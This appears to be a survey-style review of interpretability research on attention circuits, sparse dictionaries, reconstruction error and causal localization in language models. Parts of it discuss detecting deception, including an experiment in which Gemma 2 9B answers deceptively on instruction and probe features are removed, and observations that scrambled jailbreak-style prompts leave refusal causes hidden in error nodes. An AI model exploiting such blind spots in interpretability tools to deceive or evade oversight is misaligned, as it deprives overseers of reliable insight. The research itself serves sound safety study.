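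Kamath and colleagues' most surprising result came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. They had expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features on "banana" that fed the answer were fairly generic, and the differences between the yellow version and a version with red did not explain the different answers. The comparison took place in the QK circuits, and different heads carried the information in each case. Some, which they call concordance heads, attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, while others, the discordance heads, attended to it when the colour did not fit.

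Boosting "red" and suppressing "yellow" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Scaling up the output of just one head was enough to flip the answer. The same heads distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one.

This result supports the displacement claim because intervening on a neglected site changed the answer, and an account of the features on either side could not have explained why. The result comes from simple factual checks, so it is only weak evidence about whether a model's dishonest answers depend on attention in the same way. It also complicates a crude version of the streetlight charge, because the researchers explained the attention patterns using features from their work on the residual stream, the more popular site to study.

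### Studying one head across ordinary text

A head may behave differently on text that wasn't chosen for an experiment. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presents a tool for examining this. The tool finds the passages on which a head is most active, plots the head's attention there, and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. It also groups the head's queries, keys and outputs by similarity to quickly check for separate behaviours. The case studies again come from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

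One early-layer head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also has two unrelated jobs: connecting the parts of a long word that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and connecting the parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters. However, neither the attention plots nor the attributions revealed which years the head responds to. When the researchers varied the year, it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

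Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. The passages that activated it most contained no such questions. The head seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by finding content that other components have marked as relevant, such as a correct option, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Features for these cases are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but they are not certain, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on new examples.

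The third case was a head that attends mostly to places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The QK circuit produces this preference by reversing a similarity. In the residual stream, a country resembles its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). After the head's query and key projections, with the averages across countries and cities subtracted, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for foreign ones.

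On ordinary text the rule was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The QK attribution explained this by showing that an earlier head had written information about Zambia onto that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. With the names of the other African countries, the weight was mostly higher than that, with a median of 0.27.

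*Legible-by-Construction* describes the QK circuit as the legible half of a head. The Zambia example is a clear counterexample, since a plot of the attention gives no hint of Zambia. In two of the case studies, the OV circuit was easier to understand, because the answer-selection head and a head that matches line endings by sound both simply copy what they find. It was harder to explain what determines where they attend.

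HeadVis does not solve the problem of competition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. They have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which would not reveal such a rule.

### Dictionaries for attention layers

All of this requires a researcher to investigate particular heads. A dictionary of attention features would be more systematic, and Anthropic's team had tried several kinds before the July repair. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) reported preliminary results. Dictionaries trained on attention outputs produced readable features but added less to attribution graphs than the team had hoped, and they could not show how attention patterns formed.

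Their *multitoken transcoders* go further, with features that describe both what information moves and where it goes. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another, using a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns to move the information. In an 18-layer model, Jermyn and colleagues found one feature that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. But multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they cannot explain those patterns either.

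Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain attention patterns by rebuilding them from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features, but struggled to reproduce them accurately. About a thousand features, all performing some form of induction, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. The researchers suspected that the method was wrong in principle, because a QK circuit may need many dimensions at once.

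Later work suggests the same. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with Lorsa, a set of thousands of small heads of which only a few are active at a time. Each small head writes in a single direction, so its output is fairly easy to interpret. On the sum 36 + 62, three heads together identified the first number. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third for last digits of 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

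The same simplification did not work on the QK side. Performance dropped when He, Wang and colleagues gave the small heads fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads, so they kept all 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also needed 512 million parameters for each layer, eight times as many as in the original. So although a Lorsa head's output is simple, the computation that determines where it attends can be as complicated as in the original heads.

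### Other ways to explain where heads attend

Draye and colleagues change the model so that there is less attention to explain. They continue training a pretrained model with a penalty on the number of token pairs its heads connect, while keeping its prediction error close to the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent. On a letter-copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of the behaviour in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 in the original.

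The sparse model's attribution graphs were also simpler. To account for 90 per cent of the attribution on an edge, Draye and colleagues needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. Computing the contributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours. They did this part only on GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute. A more serious difficulty for safety work is that the graph describes the retrained model, which may solve the same task differently, so explaining it clearly does not show what the original was doing. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse version, which is at least conceivable because the loss of accuracy is small.

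Two other methods leave the model as it is and need no dictionary. Both use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple pieces, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a feature they want to find. They collect keys that match the query on this feature and keys that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

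$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\,\big|\,\text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\,\big|\,\text{no match}\big]$$

The number of large pieces in $\Delta C$ shows how many dimensions the head uses for the feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, membership in a category such as fruits or animals took one dimension. Lee and colleagues also gave the model lists of objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. Matching by position in the list usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by the object's identity took nine or ten. Swapping both the position and identity values between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other. Some of the attention score remained unexplained. The method also has a streetlight problem, because it finds only features that the researcher has thought of in advance.

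*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes *ACC++*, which doesn't require researchers to name a feature beforehand. It starts with a head attending to a particular token and lists everything that earlier components wrote along each of the head's query and key directions. It then removes the most influential items one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Because it measures the weight after the softmax, it accounts for competition between positions, unlike QK attributions. It repeats this procedure backwards from each head to trace a whole circuit, and needs only one run of the model.

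On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, ACC++ produced circuits in Gemma 2 2B that averaged 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for its predecessor. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that a well-known head that moves the name to the output receives different signals depending on the order of the names. Earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, but rely on vaguer structural cues when it comes first. A researcher who recorded only where the head attended would have thought the mechanism was the same for both orders.

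Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals and counted a description as informative if it fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. The largest model has the lowest figure, though three models are too few to establish a trend. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which labels head directions in a similar way, warns that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions. Another limitation of ACC++ is that it can find that an MLP wrote a decisive signal, but not what caused the MLP to write it. The March 2025 graphs could trace causes through MLPs but left attention patterns unexplained.

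### How well lit is attention now?

Public tools have begun to combine the two halves. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced that anyone could use the interpretability site Neuronpedia to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoders and Lorsa heads (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Luger and colleagues released HeadVis with data for every head in Gemma 3 1B. Work on the weights themselves now covers attention too. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) isolates parts of a GPT-2 head that normally attends to the previous token, and shows that editing them suppresses this attention at many positions.

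Researchers still treat explaining attention as optional. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, improves the transcoders used to build attribution graphs, but these still replace only the MLPs. It evaluates them partly by a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error nodes. A graph could get a perfect score without explaining why any head attended where it did, so optimising for this score gives researchers no incentive to explain attention.

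Researchers can now often find out why a particular head attended from one token to another, which was hardly possible with an attribution graph in March 2025. But nobody can yet produce a reliable inventory of what a whole attention layer does. Luger and colleagues say the field doesn't know how to do for attention, even imperfectly, what transcoders do for MLPs.

Attention over long distances is the least explained. Draye and colleagues trained their sparse GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, and the Lorsa heads for Llama-3.1-8B came from texts of at most 1,024 tokens. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to heads that frequently attend across long stretches of text, and suggest studying them to learn how a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, guides a model through a conversation. An AI agent can work through a transcript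 far longer than any of these texts. If it stops following an instruction from the beginning, the heads that should have carried that instruction forward are an obvious place to look for the cause.

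## How much computation is spread across layers, heads and unexplained error?

QK attributions and HeadVis explain one component of a model, or one link between two components, at a time. This works well only if the model's computation divides into those same components and links. It may not, because a model can build up one feature over many layers, several heads can share a function, and an activation can contain structure that a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct.

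### One feature over many layers

Writing the same feature more than once can keep it from fading as the residual stream grows. In many models the stream's length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and each component rescales the stream to a standard length before reading it. If the stream grows by 5 per cent a layer, a feature that makes up a tenth of its length at layer 5 will make up less than 4 per cent at layer 25 unless a component writes it again. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer model, and argue that a model must keep amplifying information to keep it usable.

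Single-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification as a separate feature. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A researcher who removed the feature at one layer would leave the other copies in place, and might wrongly conclude that Copenhagen hardly mattered.

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders try to gather these copies into a single feature. A crosscoder reads the residual stream at several layers together, produces one list of feature strengths $z$, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

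$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b'_\ell$$

Each feature has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can follow a concept even if the model represents it differently as it goes along. A cross-layer transcoder instead rebuilds each layer's MLP output $y_\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

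$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z_{\ell'}$$

On the Copenhagen prompt, this reduced the whole chain to features at layer 1.

Cross-layer transcoders need many more decoders than ordinary ones. A 32-layer model needs 528 decoders with a cross-layer transcoder and 32 with ordinary transcoders. Even for the small Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor. They still found cross-layer transcoders at least comparable to ordinary ones for the same training compute, because the cross-layer ones need fewer features.

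More seriously, the simpler graph may misdescribe the model. In the ordinary transcoders' graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to collect computation that is spread across layers, and their graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph hides how the model spreads the computation.

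Attention may involve several layers in the same way. Jermyn and colleagues trained one dictionary on the vectors that attention heads copy from in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, and compared it with a separate dictionary for each layer. The joint dictionary needed about half as many active features for the same error. The researchers chose those layers for their clear induction heads, so the reduction could be smaller in other layers.

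### One function, two heads

*Attention superposition* is the hypothesis that an attention layer performs more functions than it has heads, so that each head takes part in several functions and some functions involve several heads. For example, the line-width head that Luger and colleagues describe also joins up split words and years. A function shared between heads is harder to notice, because a researcher can inspect each head carefully and still miss it.

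Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) works through a small case. A toy model has to learn that if a text contains the token 0, then a later 1 is followed by 4 and a later 2 is followed by 5. Without the 0, every next token is equally likely. One head can't learn both rules, because a head that attends to the 0 copies the same information whether the current token is 1 or 2. Two heads can do it as follows:

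- Head A always attends to the current token. If that token is 1, it raises the score of 4, and if it is 2, it raises the score of 5.
- Head B attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what head A writes.

Suppose head A adds 6 to the score of the token it favours. When the current token is 1, the scores for 4 are:

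| Earlier token | Head A adds | Head B adds | Total for "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| 3 | +6 | −6 | 0 |

Two standard methods identify different heads as responsible. A researcher who adds up contributions on the first text will credit head A with the whole prediction, since head B contributed nothing. A researcher who patches in activations from the second text will pick head B, because head A's output is the same in both texts, so swapping it changes nothing. Both measurements are accurate, but the rule depends on the two heads together.

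Heads in trained models don't separate the work this neatly. In Anthropic's toy model, each head handled a subset of the rules. After working out the algorithm, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for it, but whatever the name, neither head implements the rule alone.

There is some evidence that attention heads share computation in real language models. When Jermyn et al. restricted each feature of their multitoken transcoders to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. He et al. estimate that about a quarter of their small Lorsa heads correspond to functions spread over several original heads. One of them, which predicts "you" when a phrase repeats, drew almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M.

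By that estimate, most attention functions belong mainly to one head, so studying heads individually can still be useful. But the estimate may understate how many functions are spread out, because Lorsa decomposes one layer at a time and would miss a function shared between layers.

### The part the dictionaries leave out

Even the largest dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for a cross-layer transcoder with ten million features on their 18-layer model, and 21.7 per cent for one with thirty million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attribution graphs represent this error as error nodes, and researchers can't trace anything back through them.

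An average hides how uneven the error is. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for a macro that searches a computer for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and capitalized at random. The model refused, and the graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on. This is a problem for safety work, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

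The features in a graph may also interact differently from the parts of the model they represent. The corrected copy used to draw a graph is built to match the original model's output. To test whether it also works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the activations in both and compared the effects on later layers, with attention patterns frozen.

One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so about 64 per cent of the squared length of the real change lay along the direction the copy predicted. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the disagreement grew substantially in later layers. Larger dictionaries did not help, and were slightly worse on some measures.

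The graphs ranked influences better than these figures might suggest. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. So a graph is a reasonable guide to which features to test, but it is unreliable for predicting exactly what a change at layer 5 will do by layer 15.

### What is in the dark matter?

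Researchers call the unreconstructed part of an activation *dark matter*. One might hope that it consists of features that a larger dictionary would find. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries by splitting each activation into three parts:

$$h = \hat h + Bh + r$$

Here $\hat h$ is the dictionary's reconstruction, $B$ is a matrix fitted to predict the error from the activation $h$, and $r$ is the remaining error. The linear part, $Bh$, could plausibly come from ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. The nonlinear part, $r$, is harder to explain that way.

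The linear part accounted for about half of the error, although its share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent between dictionaries. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active features, and the larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as the smaller ones. If that trend continues, researchers can gain only so much by making dictionaries bigger. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

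Engels and colleagues also checked whether the nonlinear part was noise. When they added each part back to the reconstruction inside the running model, each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the model uses both. A better method of choosing active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part. New dictionaries trained on the nonlinear part alone left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for those trained on the linear part. That gap is small, and the two parts' responses to dictionary size are better evidence that they differ in kind.

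Later work on Lorsa supports the same conclusion. He et al. compared its errors with those of sparse autoencoders on the same attention layers, and found that both tended to have large errors on the same layers and tokens, in similar directions. Lorsa reads from many token positions while an autoencoder reads from one, so the shared errors are unlikely to come from a flaw in either design. They could come from an assumption both methods share, that a layer's output is a sum of a few active directions.

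### Are the explained parts really explained?

A low reconstruction error is reassuring only if the features in the reconstruction are the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial 100-dimensional vectors generated from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

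They then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with baseline dictionaries whose training was restricted. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and the mildest let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. On some standard tests, fully trained dictionaries scored only slightly higher than the baselines, with 0.90 against 0.87 for how well a language model could describe the features, and 0.72 against 0.69 for picking out a concept with a single feature. On a test of editing one fact about a city without disturbing others, the baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

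The comparison is less damning than the phrase "random baseline" suggests, because the directions could still change during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. With directions fixed completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. But in at least one setting, picking out a concept with one feature still worked as well as with a trained dictionary, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that training found anything.

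Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and they did not try transcoders or crosscoders. Interventions on particular features, like those that changed the answer about the banana's colour, are better evidence than any of these scores. Still, error nodes don't capture the whole problem, because even a graph with few of them could contain features that describe the activations well but correspond to nothing the model uses in its computation.

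### How much of the model does a prediction need?

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model each prediction depends on. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, without using dictionaries. They treated each model as a graph whose edges are contributions to the residual stream, such as what one head copies from one token to another, or what one MLP writes at one token. Working backwards from the output, they built a smaller graph by repeatedly adding the edge that supplied the largest share of the input to a point already included. They then deleted all other edges and compared the predictions with the full model's.

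| Share of edges kept | What the reduced model recovers | Where the edges are |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% | The most likely next token | Mostly early and early-middle layers |
| About 1% | The top 40 to 60% of the probability | A growing share in later layers |
| More than 1% | The rest of the distribution, slowly | Increasingly later layers and attention |

In Qwen3-14B, early and early-middle layers supplied about 80 per cent of the edges in the 0.1 per cent core. The core components used for two random passages overlapped by about half, which is more than one might expect. Less certain predictions tended to need more edges, but the average correlation was only 0.22.

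The figure of 0.1 per cent makes the computation sound smaller than it is. Nearly all edges are attention edges, because every head has one for every pair of tokens, whereas a whole MLP with thousands of neurons counts as a single edge at each token. In an example from Kervadec and colleagues, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges when it reads 100 tokens. A core of 0.1 per cent would have about 5,000. About a fifth of the core's edges are MLPs, so this core would include about 1,000 of the graph's 3,100 MLP steps, or nearly a third. On a text of 50 tokens, it would include about a sixth of the MLP steps.

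A better way of choosing edges might find a smaller core, since the size of a contribution is only a rough guide to its importance. Deleting edges can also push a model into states it never normally reaches.

The concentration in early layers is only a weak reason to object to the usual choice of middle layers for dictionaries, because the residual stream at a middle layer receives whatever the early layers have written. A dictionary there is more likely to miss the later refinements. However, all the texts were short Wikipedia passages, and next-word predictions on such text provide little evidence about which layers help determine whether a model misleads someone.

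### Could something dangerous be in the remainder?

These percentages measure how much of an activation, or of a prediction, an explanation covers, not how much dangerous computation a model contains. The uncovered part may consist of grammar, spelling or the details of an unusual name. When the model received the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro, the error nodes obscured whatever led it to refuse, as its developers wanted it to.

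By the same reasoning, a small unexplained error isn't very reassuring, because a behaviour can depend on a very small part of an activation. Researchers can switch refusal on and off with one direction among thousands, for example. On the artificial data, the dictionaries missed mainly rare features. If a model seldom represents an intention to deceive in the text used to train a dictionary, the dictionary may therefore have no feature for it. This is a reason to include examples of deception in that text, but it isn't evidence that such a feature exists.

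Researchers could test the suspicion directly by taking a model that deceives in a known situation, replacing its activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, and seeing whether it still deceives. If it does, the deception doesn't depend on the reconstruction error at that site. If the deception stops while the model's other abilities survive, and restoring the error brings it back, researchers would have reason to look for the cause in the error. Engels and colleagues made similar substitutions, but they measured the effect on next-token prediction in general, not on deception.

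## What does it prove to find a behaviour in one component?

Suppose a researcher tries the substitution just described, and a model that used to deceive stops doing so when one component's output changes. It is tempting to conclude that the deception happens in that component. But researchers use the word localization for at least four findings, and this experiment supports only some of them:

1. *Readable*: a probe trained on the activations at a site can predict the property on new text.
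2. *Controllable*: some change to the activations at the site produces the behaviour or stops it.
3. *Necessary*: the behaviour disappears when the researcher removes what the site normally contributes.
4. *Computed there*: on ordinary runs, the site takes in the ingredients and puts out the result, and later layers use that result.

People who ask where a model deceives usually want to know which component computes the deception. A component may not compute a behaviour even if a probe can read the relevant information from it, swapping its activations changes the output, and removing it stops the behaviour. Suppose a model answers "France" when asked which country Paris is in. A probe could learn to read the country from the vector for the raw token "Paris", swapping in the vector for "Rome" would change the answer to "Italy", and removing the vector would leave the model with no city to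 answer about. But that vector is only the input, before the model has computed anything.

### Two heads that do the same job

The test for necessity can also miss components that contribute to the behaviour. Suppose two attention heads send the same signal, and a later MLP adds 5 to the score of the right answer if it receives the signal from either head or both. If only one head is removed, the MLP still adds 5, so the test finds neither head necessary.

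| Head 1 | Head 2 | Score added | How a researcher gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 5 | Run the model normally |
| Off | On | 5 | Remove head 1, or remove both and restore head 2 |
| On | Off | 5 | Remove head 2, or remove both and restore head 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | Remove both |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, removing both destroys the behaviour, and then restoring either one brings it back completely. A researcher who removes head 2 from the normal run sees no change and concludes that head 2 is unimportant. Another, who starts with both heads off and restores head 1, sees the behaviour return in full and concludes that head 1 is responsible. Both measured the same score with head 1 on and head 2 off (the third row), but they disagree because they compared it with different starting points.

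*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. It contrasts this with an AND gate, where the MLP needs both signals, so removing either head destroys the behaviour and restoring only one has no effect. In an ADDER gate, each head contributes its own share, and both the removal and restoration experiments detect both heads.

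Most methods for finding circuits start from a normal run and remove connections. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that these methods can find every connection in an AND or ADDER gate but miss at least part of an OR gate. Methods that start from a disrupted run and restore connections find OR and ADDER gates but miss part of each AND gate. Some removal methods test connections one at a time and never put back what they have removed, so when two paths are redundant, they keep whichever they test last. The circuit they report therefore depends partly on the order of testing.

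The remedy is to run both searches and compare the results. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small, and labelled a connection OR if only the restoring search found it. In the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, OR gates almost always combined heads that earlier researchers had assigned the same function, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This pattern is better evidence of real backups than the labels, which follow from how the two searches work. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so ordinary removal experiments may still find much of what matters on this task.

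Testing heads in groups would also reveal redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. A model with 1,024 heads has about 178 million groups of three.

### Components that compensate after a removal

In the example above, both heads were already active. In real models, a component may also start contributing more after a researcher removes another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by comparing two measures of a component's importance. Its *direct effect* is what it adds to a token's score with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the score changes when a researcher replaces the component's output and lets later layers respond.

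McGrath and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts and usually found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising, because damage to one layer should also spoil the layers that rely on it. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token lowered it less.

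Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single heads, using ordinary training text and several families of models. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the logit is the score of the correct next token and DE is the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

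Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token ended up with a higher score than it had before the head was removed. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, which most analyses ignore. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what is left.

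Some of the compensation for a removed component, or self-repair, can come from components that normally work against the right answer. When three heads that copy the right name to the output are removed from GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair to two later heads that usually lower the right name's score.

If a behaviour barely changes when a researcher removes a component, that component may still have produced it in the intact model, because another component can take over after the removal. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to have such a backup. They also point out that it is then unclear whether to attribute the behaviour to the original component or its replacement. The original seems to be the right answer when explaining what the model did on a given run, but someone trying to prevent the behaviour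 has to deal with both.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in nearly identical form in the Atari game console. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would each still start.

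Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two. By the usual logic of such experiments, a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong would be a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to need. The results probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

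The same thing could happen with a language model. If a model stops deceiving after a researcher removes a head, that head might track who is speaking, or keep the user's question available. To check, the researcher would need to see whether removing it also affects other behaviours that depend on the same information. Jonas and Kording think their own experiment would have told them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. This is one argument for the narrow tasks that critics of interpretability complain about. Trained models also have backups of the kind just described, so removing an important component may fail to reveal its importance more often than it did in the processor.

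### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested the gap between the first two findings on the list. They studied how Gemma 2 9B answered "True" or "False" to factual statements when instructed to answer deceptively. They used an existing probe, a direction in the residual stream after layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and asked which features account for the probe's effect on the answer.

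They ranked the 16,384 features of a published dictionary in two ways. The first was by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, $c_i = w^{\top}d_i$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ the feature's. The second was by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature, which they estimated with gradients. The two lists had little in common, with only 12 features in the top 100 of both. They then removed 16 features at a time:

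| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributors to the probe, counting how strongly each feature was active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. A researcher who tried to explain the model by listing the features closest to a successful probe would therefore have picked mostly the wrong ones.

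The result is less negative than the title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the probe detects something the model uses. A researcher can also find most of the responsible features from the probe by taking into account how active each feature is, as the first row of the table shows.

But changing the answers didn't make the model honest. In a test of 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40 to 33 per cent. This shows that the features affect which word the model outputs, but not that the model computes the deception there. The results come from one model and one layer, and even removing the whole direction left more than four-fifths of the answers unchanged.

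### Editing a fact where the model doesn't keep it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

They located each fact with *causal tracing*. The researcher takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", after which the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

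$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, restored site}) - p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

Hase and colleagues edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. ROME's inventors had chosen which layer to edit partly based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

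Tracing did not help predict which layer to edit for an individual fact. At ROME's usual layer, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

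Those two percentages make the case look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. When Hase and colleagues included other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

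Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing measure different things, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where a change can override the fact. Many layers could hold a given fact, and a strong edit to one of them may override whatever the others contribute. A successful edit at a site therefore doesn't confirm that the model stored the fact there.

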